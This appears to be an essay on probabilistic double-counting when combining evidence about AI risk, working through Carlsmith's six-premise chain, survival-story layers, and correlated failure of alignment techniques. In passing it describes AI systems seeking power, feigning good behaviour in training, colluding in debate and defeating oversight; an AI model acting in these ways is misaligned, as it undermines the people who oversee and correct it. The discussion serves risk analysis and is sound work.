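# Combining lines of evidence about AI risk when they share premises

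## Evidence, independence and double-counting

Claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on very different kinds of evidence. Someone who argues that people could lose control of advanced AI systems may cite theoretical arguments about how goal-seeking machines would behave, trends in AI capabilities, records of incidents, laboratory experiments and surveys of experts. Someone who argues that a particular system is safe enough to release draws on the same kinds of material. Each of these is a line of evidence, meaning a body of observations or an argument, together with the premises that connect it to the claim.

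When independent lines of evidence agree, the agreement deserves a good deal of weight, and people on both sides often claim this kind of agreement. But lines of evidence about AI frequently share premises, data, instruments or sources. Anyone who gives each line full weight then counts the shared information more than once, which is called double-counting. A small part of probability theory is enough to measure how far this distorts a conclusion.

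### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, describes how a piece of evidence should change confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The odds before the evidence arrives are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

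new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. So even a very surprising event is not evidence for or against the claim if it would be just as surprising whether or not the claim is true.

*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) explains the rule with boxes of balls. Some boxes hold only white balls, and the others hold one white ball and twelve black ones. A player picks a box without knowing its type and draws a white ball. The chance of drawing white is 1 for an all-white box and 1 in 13 for a mixed one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white box is 13. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 13 to 1, a probability of about 93%. The player puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again. The ratio for this draw is also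 13. Multiplying the two ratios gives 169, which raises the probability to 99.4%.

The multiplication works because the ball went back. For a given box, the result of the first draw makes no difference to the next. When that does not hold, a more general formula applies. For a claim H and two pieces of evidence E1 and E2, with the upright bar read as "given",

joint ratio = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H)] × [P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not H)]

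The last bracket is the likelihood ratio of E2 for someone who already has E1. If the player looks again at the ball in her hand instead of drawing another, it is white whichever box it came from, so the last bracket equals 1 and the joint ratio stays at 13. If she instead leaves the ball out of the box and draws another white one, the evidence is conclusive, because a mixed box started with only one white ball. Dependence can strengthen or weaken evidence, but double-counting arises in the weakening case, where a later item partly repeats an earlier one.

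The same arithmetic applies to reports. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10% and three reports support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| | Three independent reports | Three copies of one report |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 9 (10%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| After one | 3 to 9 (25%) | 3 to 9 (25%) |
| After two | 9 to 9 (50%) | 3 to 9 (25%) |
| After three | 27 to 9 (75%) | 3 to 9 (25%) |

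A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports gives the claim a probability of 75% when the evidence supports 25%. The error grows quickly with the number of copies. Ten copies, each counted at full weight, would give a ratio of 59,049 and a probability above 99.9%, even though the only evidence is one report that was three times more probable if the claim was true than if it was false. Some people prefer to work with the logarithms of the ratios, which are added rather than multiplied. D'Agostini traces this practice, and the phrase "weight of evidence", to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

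### Independence given the claim

Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once one fixes the truth or falsity of the claim, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. Such evidence is usually still dependent while the claim is in doubt. In the box game, the chance of a white ball on the first draw is about 54%. After one white ball, the player suspects an all-white box, and the chance that the next ball will be white rises to about 93%. If someone then tells her which type of box she holds, her earlier draws no longer affect the chance, which is 100% for the all-white box and 1 in 13 for the other type.

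This holds for any evidence worth having. Let p be the prior probability of the claim, let a1 and a2 be the probabilities of two pieces of evidence if it is true, and let b1 and b2 be their probabilities if it is false. If the two are conditionally independent, then

P(E1 and E2) − P(E1) × P(E2) = p(1 − p)(a1 − b1)(a2 − b2)

The left side measures how strongly the two pieces of evidence go together overall. It is zero only if the claim was already certain to be true or certain to be false, or if at least one piece is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and so worthless as evidence. Two good thermometers in one room agree because both respond to the temperature, and nobody would discard one for that reason. Agreement should cause concern only if it remains after we hold fixed the fact that both pieces are supposed to track.

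The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann use the same condition to model independent sources in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. Whether a source delivers its report depends on the fact it reports on, and, given that fact, the other sources' reports make no difference. Bovens and Hartmann distinguish independence from reliability. A source that flips a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a statement is fully independent, but its likelihood ratio is 1, and so is the joint ratio of a hundred such sources.

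The condition must hold both when the claim is true and when it is false, and most problems arise when it is false. A claim can be false in many ways, some of which would make several lines of evidence seem to support it together. Suppose it is false that AI systems of a certain type deceive their users, but the wording of a popular test draws deceptive-looking answers from almost any system. A positive result on one system then makes a positive result on the next more likely. Such a result is an artefact, meaning that the method or setting produces it whether or not the claim is true.

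### The second copy of the newspaper

A well-known example of double-counting comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where a man buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it printed is true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2012) places the example in a discussion of private language. Wittgenstein imagines a person who checks a memory against a table that exists only in his imagination, and objects that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The remembered table cannot confirm the memory because the table itself is supported only by memory. For the newspapers, the last bracket in the formula above is 1, because given the first copy, the second is certain to carry the same story whether or not the story is true.

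In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) add a middle case, where the man buys two different papers that both took the story from one wire service. This is stronger evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than two papers that did their own reporting. The second paper's editors might have refused a story they had grounds to doubt, so their printing it adds some evidence. If the first paper has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second multiplies that by, say, 1.2, odds of 1 to 9 become 3.6 to 9, or a probability of about 29%. Most of the dependence in evidence about AI is partial in this way, so deleting the second item would also be a mistake.

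Shiller and colleagues' model has the same problem. It uses 206 indicators, such as whether the system represents itself, to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats indicators that bear on the same underlying trait as conditionally independent. Shiller and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since many of the indicators reflect capabilities with a common cause, and that it risks double-counting. They think the model's structure partly limits the resulting error, because related indicators affect the result only through the trait they share. However many of them agree, they can do no more than establish that trait.

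People often learn late that several reports share a source. D'Ambrosio's *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013, written in the 1980s) borrows an example from the decision analyst Max Henrion. After the Chernobyl accident, a listener hears on the radio that several thousand people may already have died. She gives the report little credence at first, and more as other stations and newspapers repeat it. Days later she learns that all of them relied on one wire report, itself based on one unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow. D'Ambrosio ran a version of this through a program. A radio report put belief in the deaths at 0.7, and a newspaper report, which the program assumed to be independent, raised it to 0.91. (This is the chance that at least one of two independent reports is right when each has a 0.7 chance. The odds rule, from even prior odds, would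 give about 0.84.) When D'Ambrosio entered that the two reports had the same source, belief went back to 0.7. The correction was easy because the program had stored independence as a separate assumption, which it could withdraw without rebuilding everything else.

Copying of this sort is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article at another outlet. Of the 150 linked pairs it labelled, 52 were wire copy, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared page text such as login notices. The true extent of copying is probably larger, since the sample left out many articles that a copy could have matched, and the software missed all 600 copies that language models had reworded for the study.

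They also tested whether language models discount copies when judging claims. The models had to say whether statements about invented people were true, so the news reports they were given were almost their only evidence. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false statements after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets; for phi4 the figures were 21% and 90%. Adding a note that the reprints were all one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76% after three reprints without the note and none with it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the larger model discounted the copies only when told about their common source, which is a weakness wherever people use such models to summarise evidence.

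### Four ways in which lines come to depend on one another

Shared text is easy to spot compared with the links between lines of evidence about AI, most of which fall under four heads.

Two lines of evidence may depend on the same premise, and both would be weaker if it were false. For example, the argument that AI systems will seek power and the argument that they will resist shutdown both depend on the premise that these systems will pursue goals over long periods. Someone who doubts this premise has the same reason to doubt both arguments. A simple formula relates the joint weight of the two arguments to the probability of the premise.

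Lines of evidence may also share data. If two forecasters fit different curves to the same benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI ability), their agreement gives some reassurance about the choice of curve but none about the scores.

Studies that share an instrument or method remain dependent even when each collects new data. If two laboratories test different AI systems for deception but use the same automated grader, a grader that often mistakes honest answers for deceptive ones will produce alarming results in both. Evidence of safety has the same problem, since a grader that misses deception can make both systems look safer than they are.

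Finally, people influence one another. An AI researcher who answers a survey with a figure she took from a colleague's well-known forecast adds little evidence beyond that forecast. Statisticians sometimes describe this loss using the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would give an estimate as precise as the dependent ones do. This kind of influence is hard to detect. Metales and colleagues could use their software to reduce the number of copies, but they had no way to correct for outlets that agree on a false story and each write it up separately.

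Two lines of evidence can share several of these links at once. One way to look for them is to suppose that the claim is false even though one line supports it, then ask what could have gone wrong and whether the same fault would mislead the other line.

This step is needed even when two lines look very different. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish "ontic" independence, where lines depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence. They argue that ontic independence, as philosophers usually understand it, is not enough for an argument from agreement. Suppose a company runs a laboratory experiment and keeps a log of incidents with its products. The two share no data, but if the same managers hold back bad news from both, both will look reassuring even when the product is dangerous. The philosopher Schupbach goes further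 and finds the usual formal definitions of diverse evidence unsatisfactory, preferring an account based on explanation. This dispute is about what makes agreement persuasive in science, and it does not affect the general formula for the joint ratio, which follows from the laws of probability alone.

### Linked and convergent reasons

Argument theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how premises support conclusions, has a related distinction between linked and convergent reasons, which Stephen Thomas introduced in a 1977 textbook. Linked reasons support a conclusion only together. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives the example that there is no life on Mars, because the atmosphere there is in a stable equilibrium and life would have disturbed it. Convergent reasons each give some support alone. His example is a case against the death penalty on the grounds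 that it violates human rights codes, is irreversible after a wrongful conviction, and deters no better than a long prison term. A reader who rejects the point about deterrence can still weigh the other two.

Convergent reasons need not be probabilistically independent. If two newspapers print the same wire report, their articles are convergent reasons, since either would give some reason to believe the story without the other. But a reader who multiplied the articles' likelihood ratios would count the wire report twice.

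Philosophers disagree about whether separate arguments for a conclusion can together justify it more than the strongest one does alone. Hitchcock reports that John Pollock doubted this and took the conclusion to be only as well justified as the strongest single argument makes it. Pollock held that when two witnesses persuade more than one, their statements are premises of one larger argument. Marcin Selinger disagrees, and gives a formula by which two independent arguments that each give a conclusion an acceptability of 3/4, with 1/2 as the neutral point, together give it 7/8. Hitchcock regards this as an unresolved clash of intuitions. The odds rule can produce something close to both answers. From even prior odds, two reports that would each give 75% alone give 90% if they are conditionally independent and 75% if one copies the other. Pollock's point about witnesses also applies here, because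 the larger argument needs the premise that the witnesses did not consult each other, and that premise may be false.

Hitchcock's main thesis is that "linked" and "convergent" describe how premises support a claim, and apply to whole arguments only indirectly. Classifying an argument means judging how best to evaluate it. The case for splitting its premises into separate reasons may be about as strong as the case against, and then there may be no fact about whether the argument is linked or convergent. He also rejects the popular test of deleting a premise to see whether the support collapses, because anyone who applies it must first evaluate the argument, which the classification was supposed to help with.

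It is often unclear whether the premises of an argument about AI support its conclusion separately or only together. Suppose someone argues that AI systems pose a serious danger because they are becoming more capable and because developers cannot reliably control which goals they acquire. These could be two separate signs of danger. But a critic could reply that the premises support the conclusion only together, because capability does no harm in a system with good goals and bad goals do little harm in a weak system. The argument's wording fits either reading. Refuting the premise about goals would leave part of the support standing on the first reading, but almost none on the second.

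## Stating the claim and separating chains from parallel support

The conclusion partly determines whether premises about capability and goals support it separately or only together. "AI poses a serious danger" could mean that AI systems will cause expensive accidents within a few years, or that they will one day take control of the world away from people. A log of small accidents is good evidence for the first claim and weak evidence for the second. Anyone combining lines of evidence therefore has to first specify the harm being claimed, its cause, and the date by which it would occur.

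### What harm, by when, and how

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the claim that by 2070 AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He chose 2070 to remind himself and his readers that many of them can expect to live to see whether the claim is true. Because the claim is limited to harm from unintended power-seeking, it excludes other terrible outcomes, such as a dictator using obedient AI systems to seize permanent control, or a catastrophe caused by faulty systems that never sought power.

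Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity within the next few thousand years. Their question differs from Carlsmith's in both the period and the outcomes it covers. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They also count destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which Carlsmith leaves out. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which Carlsmith might well count as disempowerment.

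One of Cappelen and colleagues' illustrative calculations comes to 6.25%, and Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%. These figures don't confirm each other, because Carlsmith's covers the period up to 2070 and the other covers the next few thousand years. Someone who believed 5% for the shorter period would normally give a higher figure for the longer one, and Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise his number.

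A claim can also be too precise. Carlsmith did not try to make his wording exact enough for a prediction market, and he warns that over-precise versions can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. For example, a claim that AI systems will seize a particular country's power grid in a particular year would be easy to check, but it would leave out most of what worries people. With a vague claim, though, two people who disagree may be thinking of different events.

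### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith splits his claim into six premises, which form a chain because all of them must be true for the catastrophe to happen in the way he describes. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and base those plans on a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would bring them. The table calls these "advanced systems", and its last column gives the running product of Carlsmith's probabilities.

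| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
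| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt the premises. He thinks the third may be false because developers might find it fairly easy to train out the power-seeking they can observe, and because ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. The fourth may be false because smaller incidents would probably come first and prompt a response. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about what six hurricanes like Katrina would cost, is very far from disempowering humanity.

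He treats these numbers as rough. When he put low and high figures into the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell from it which ones he had come to find more likely.

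Most lines of evidence about AI bear on one or two of these premises rather than on the whole chain. A trend in capabilities supports the first premise. An incident in which a system acted outside its instructions supports the third or the fourth. Two such incidents at unrelated companies would give parallel support, because each bears on the same premise without depending on the other. The trend and the incident support different premises, so they are not two separate arguments for catastrophe. Experts who estimate the overall risk address the conclusion directly, although they may have relied on the same premises to reach their figures.

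Evidence for one premise in a chain raises the probability of the conclusion much less than equally strong evidence for the conclusion itself. Suppose a new capability trend is ten times more probable if the first premise is true than if it is false, and has no bearing on the other premises. The odds of the first premise rise from 65:35 to 650:35, or a probability of about 95%, but the probability of the whole chain rises only from 5.1% to 7.5%. Even certainty about the first premise would raise it only to 7.9%.

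Suppose that an incident has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the third premise and no bearing on the rest. That premise rises from 40% to 87%, and the trend and the incident together bring the chain to about 16%. Someone who treated both as direct evidence of catastrophe would multiply the odds of the conclusion by 10 twice and get 84%. This mistake can occur even when the two lines share no data or premises. A likelihood ratio is specific to a claim. The trend has a ratio of 10 for the first premise but only about 1.5 for catastrophe, because on Carlsmith's figures most of the futures without a catastrophe also contain advanced AI.

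### Correlation in chains and in alternative routes

Each of Carlsmith's figures is the probability of a premise given that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the premises depend on one another. The error is to multiply unconditional probabilities when the premises are dependent.

Suppose that some common factor has an even chance of holding. If it holds, each of two events has a probability of 0.9, and if it does not, each has a probability of 0.1. Once the factor is fixed, neither event affects the other. Taken alone, each event has a probability of 0.5, so someone who overlooked the factor would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both events and 0.75 for at least one. The correct figures are

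both occur: 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

at least one occurs: 0.5 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.495 + 0.095 = 0.59

Conditional probabilities give the same result. If the first event occurs, the probability of the common factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the probability of the second event from 0.5 to 0.82. The probability of both events is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

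Overlooking the common factor makes harm look less likely than it is if harm requires both events, as in a chain, and more likely than it is if either event is enough to cause harm. Both errors are larger with four or six events than with two.

| Number of events | All occur, with the common factor | All occur, if independent | At least one occurs, with the common factor | At least one occurs, if independent |
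|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 59% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 6.3% | 67% | 94% |
| 6 | 27% | 1.6% | 73% | 98% |

Fierce competition between AI developers could make several steps in Carlsmith's chain more likely by strengthening the incentives to build advanced systems, tempting companies to release them too early, and making it harder to agree on a response when something went wrong. Alternative routes to harm can also share a requirement. A terrorist group could cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a weapon, and an AI system could cause one by seizing power by itself, but both are impossible if nobody can build AI that powerful. A critic who lists many separate ways AI could go wrong and concludes that at least one is almost certain may be overlooking such a requirement.

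Events can also make one another less likely. Carlsmith expects that serious failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, so an early failure might reduce the chance of a later and larger one. Multiplying probabilities without accounting for this would overstate the risk from the chain. Dependence between events can make AI look safer or more dangerous, depending on the sign of the correlation and whether the harm requires all of the events or only one.

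### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes his reasoning. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

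The article allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August. Silver's more likely mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, his support was probably stronger than Silver had supposed, and in that case his chances at the fifth and sixth were well above 50%. The last row of the table above has the same structure. Six events that each have a 50% chance will all occur with a probability of 1.6% if they are independent, and 27% if they share a strong common factor.

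The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) quotes the three problems Yudkowsky saw in it. People multiply probabilities that don't take the earlier stages into account, and even those who try to do so adjust less for an imagined success than for one they witness. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of the stages. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single premise can give at most 53% to a conclusion with six premises, and at most 12% to one with twenty. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way and called it "a doomed methodology" in a passage quoted in the wiki article.

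Carlsmith gives much the same warnings about his own argument. Readers may struggle to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The answer may also depend too much on the number of premises. Finally, his conclusion could be true even if some premises were false, for instance if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity despite having little incentive to do so. For this reason he regards his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

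To reduce the effect of the number of premises, Carlsmith wrote a version with three. He gives 65% to advanced systems becoming possible, 35% to the difficulty of making them safe, and 20% to the systems then disempowering people on a catastrophic scale, for a product of 4.6%. This is close to the original result but adds little support to it, because Carlsmith adjusted his probabilities to be consistent across the versions and admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. The short version is useful mainly because it shows that his probability for the difficulty premise depends on the incentives to build advanced systems. In the long version, he gives that premise 40%, assuming the incentives are strong. In the short version, he gives it 35% without that assumption. Since he puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, these figures imply that he would give the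 difficulty premise only about 15% if the incentives were weak.

Carlsmith replies to critics of long chains that a very short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. Someone who gives 20% to "AI takes over" in one step may never have asked whether companies would release such systems, or whether governments would react after the first disaster. He adds that a possible bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do have many requirements.

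Kaufman goes further and defends the method in general. Yudkowsky had used as a bad example a post in which Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman replies that each of his figures did assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, he gave little weight to the possibility that simulating him would cost too much, because computers would probably be very cheap in a society with the technology to revive him. He concedes that this kind of imagining is difficult, and that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%. Still, he points out that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he thinks they do much better this way than by guessing the total.

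The comparison with websites gives Kaufman's case limited support. A business can estimate the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has a record of worlds in which AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, so the later figures in Carlsmith's chain have to come from imagination. But Yudkowsky's objections concern the figures that people put into the formula, and each can be addressed without giving up the method. An assessor can check each figure by supposing that the earlier premises have come true and asking what else would then be different about the world.

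Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* raises the same problem in another form. It collects many people's probabilities for the premises in Carlsmith's model. It then builds artificial respondents by combining one person's answer to the first premise with another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies each set of answers together. Critics objected that the answers are correlated. A person who is pessimistic about one premise may be pessimistic about the next, and mixing answers from different people removes that correlation.

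Two respondents are enough to show the effect. An optimist gives two premises 0.1 each, and a pessimist gives them 0.9 each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. Pairing each answer to the first premise with each answer to the second gives 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.25. The two averages match the figures in the common-factor example because the respondents' outlook is the common factor here.

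In Froolow's data, the average was about 9.6% for the artificial respondents and about 17.3% when each real person's own answers were multiplied together. Froolow thought mixing might lower the result by about half, and did not regard this as fatal when the estimates range over several orders of magnitude. The geometric means, which are averages on a multiplicative scale, also differed, at 1.6% for the artificial respondents and 2.3% for the real ones. Correlation cannot explain this second gap, because with a complete set of answers the two geometric means would be identical however strongly the answers were correlated, as they are for the optimist and the pessimist (0.09 either way). Some respondents had skipped questions, which may also account for part of the difference between the ordinary averages.

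It is also unclear whether the correlation should be kept. Pessimists may give high figures throughout because they see that one fact about the world would make several premises true, in which case mixing their answers discards real information about how the premises are related. But if they do so only because of their temperament, mixing may remove an error. A survey alone cannot establish that two events are correlated, because people's opinions about the events can be correlated even when the events are not.

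### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories extremely powerful AI arrives, but either its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people can reliably detect and disable any system that would (oversight). They treat the four as layers of protection and compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. The probability of destruction is then

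P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | no plateau, alignment fails)

This is also a chain, but each link is a protection failing. Cappelen and colleagues work through the calculation for several imaginary people. In the table, each story's figure is the chance that the story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

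| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper concludes that reasonable-looking disagreements about the separate stories lead to enormous disagreements about the total probability of destruction, and that it is hard to keep this total very low without great confidence somewhere. For example, if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75% chance in the remaining cases to keep the probability of destruction below 5%. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance,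 the paper reports a probability of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that this framing shifts the burden of proof. Sceptics can object that stories about destruction sound speculative, but anyone who has to explain how humanity survives must defend a speculative story too. This is a fair point about the debate, but it does not settle what the starting probabilities should be. The arithmetic also somewhat weakens their case, because adding another survival story can only lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, just as adding a premise to Carlsmith's chain can.

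The dependence between the layers matters more. Cappelen and colleagues write that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent of challenges to other stories", but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Alignment and oversight both rely on people and devices that can fail, both have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, and both would be harder if AI systems and humanity had a conflict of interest. If four layers each have a 50% chance of failure, the probability that all four fail is 6.25% when they are independent, and 33% when they share a factor as strong as the one in the common-factor example.

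Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies to the paper on this point. He grants that the formula is correct and asks what figures a person with no further information should put into it. The moderate optimist gives each layer 50%. But Grossi observes that the most promising way to oversee powerful AI systems is probably to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. So he divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and gives each kind half of the 50%. If alignment has failed, the first kind is useless, and the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of destruction becomes

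0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but a rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research. By the time oversight is needed, the ban has also failed, so only a third of the original 50% chance of success remains. Oversight now has about an 83% chance of failing, which brings the total to 10.4%.

The direction of this argument is convincing, but the exact figures are not. They depend on how many kinds of oversight a person happens to list and on giving each kind the same weight, a principle Grossi himself calls controversial. They are also not quite consistent. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would certainly make oversight work, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight by aligned AI does too, but his division gives it only 25%. And someone who had answered the conditional question properly,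 by excluding all help from aligned AI before settling on 50%, would have nothing to correct. The reply works best as a warning that 50% is a natural answer to whether oversight will work, but a much less natural answer to whether it will work after alignment and the ban have both failed.

Other links between the layers depend on what people do. Grossi suggests that an attempt to ban AI research could fail and leave the world worse off. In his scenario, funding for AI research ends but powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself, and by then people's methods of controlling it are out of date. Cappelen and colleagues describe a link in the other direction, where the early success of one layer makes another less likely to come into use. They imagine a safety technology that in 2030 stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since there is no disaster, nobody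 bans the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The four stories may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a reader could add a layer for "other survival stories", but Grossi points out that nobody knows what probability to give it. A fifth layer with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the figure would instead fall to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that any total depends on an assumption about the unknown stories. He adds that nobody knows how those stories are linked to the four named ones, so even the figures for the named layers may be less reliable than they look.

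### Safety techniques that fail together

Evidence that a particular AI system is safe has the same structure. A developer may use several fallible techniques to make a system safe and argue that they are unlikely to all fail at the same time. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is standard practice in fields such as nuclear power. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk depends on whether the techniques fail together. Ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 10% will all fail with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with one technique.

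Even an imperfect correlation can remove most of the benefit of using several techniques. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that would defeat all ten techniques at once, the probability of total failure is at least 1%, however many more techniques of the same kind the developer adds.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for aligning AI systems across seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They find that the failure conditions overlap a good deal, especially among methods that are cheap and fit easily into how companies now train their systems. Three of these methods are training a system on human ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. All three could fail if a system learned early on to feign good behaviour, if judging work were hardly easier than doing it, or if good behaviour in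 training did not carry over to new situations. A developer who had used all three would have much weaker evidence of safety than the number of methods suggests.

Some of the other techniques have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This might expose a system that was pretending to behave well, but it would not work if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering adjusts the patterns inside a system that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion would not undermine it, but early deception could. Dung and Mai think the two techniques could work well together if developers can combine them in practice. A third group of proposals has fewer of the shared weaknesses but would be expensive or produce less capable systems, so companies might not use them. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about each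 technique rather than testing it, and they call the analysis exploratory.

They also conclude that a less reliable technique can be more worth developing than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from existing techniques. Suppose a developer already has a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first also fails, lowers the chance of joint failure to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 2%.

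## How many separate arguments for AI risk there are

Arguments that share a premise can fail together, just as safety techniques can. To see how much a list of arguments depends on shared premises, one can list each argument's premises, assume the premises are false one at a time, and see which arguments still hold.

### Ten arguments and the premises they need

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suits this exercise, because AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks each argument into a few short steps. In outline, the arguments are:

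- *Competent non-aligned agents*: People will build AI systems that pursue goals, will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to gain power. AI systems will then direct the future in ways that are bad for people.
- *Second species*: Humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating. AI will be like a new species with abilities superior to ours, so it will dominate us.
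- *Loss of control via inferiority*: AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions to it and lose control of the future, which will then probably go badly.
- *Loss of control via speed*: AI will make events move so fast that people have no time for meaningful choices, and a future that people do not help to choose will probably go badly.
- *Human non-alignment*: People who agree about what is good in today's world might, with far more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. AI may give some of them that power.
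- *Catastrophic tools*: Some technologies other than AI could threaten humanity. AI will speed up their development and put them within reach of more people.
- *Powerful black boxes*: Developers produce AI systems by repeated adjustment and do not understand how the results work. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted effects, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.
- *Multi-agent dynamics*: Competition can lead to results that nobody wants, and AI will make competition more intense.
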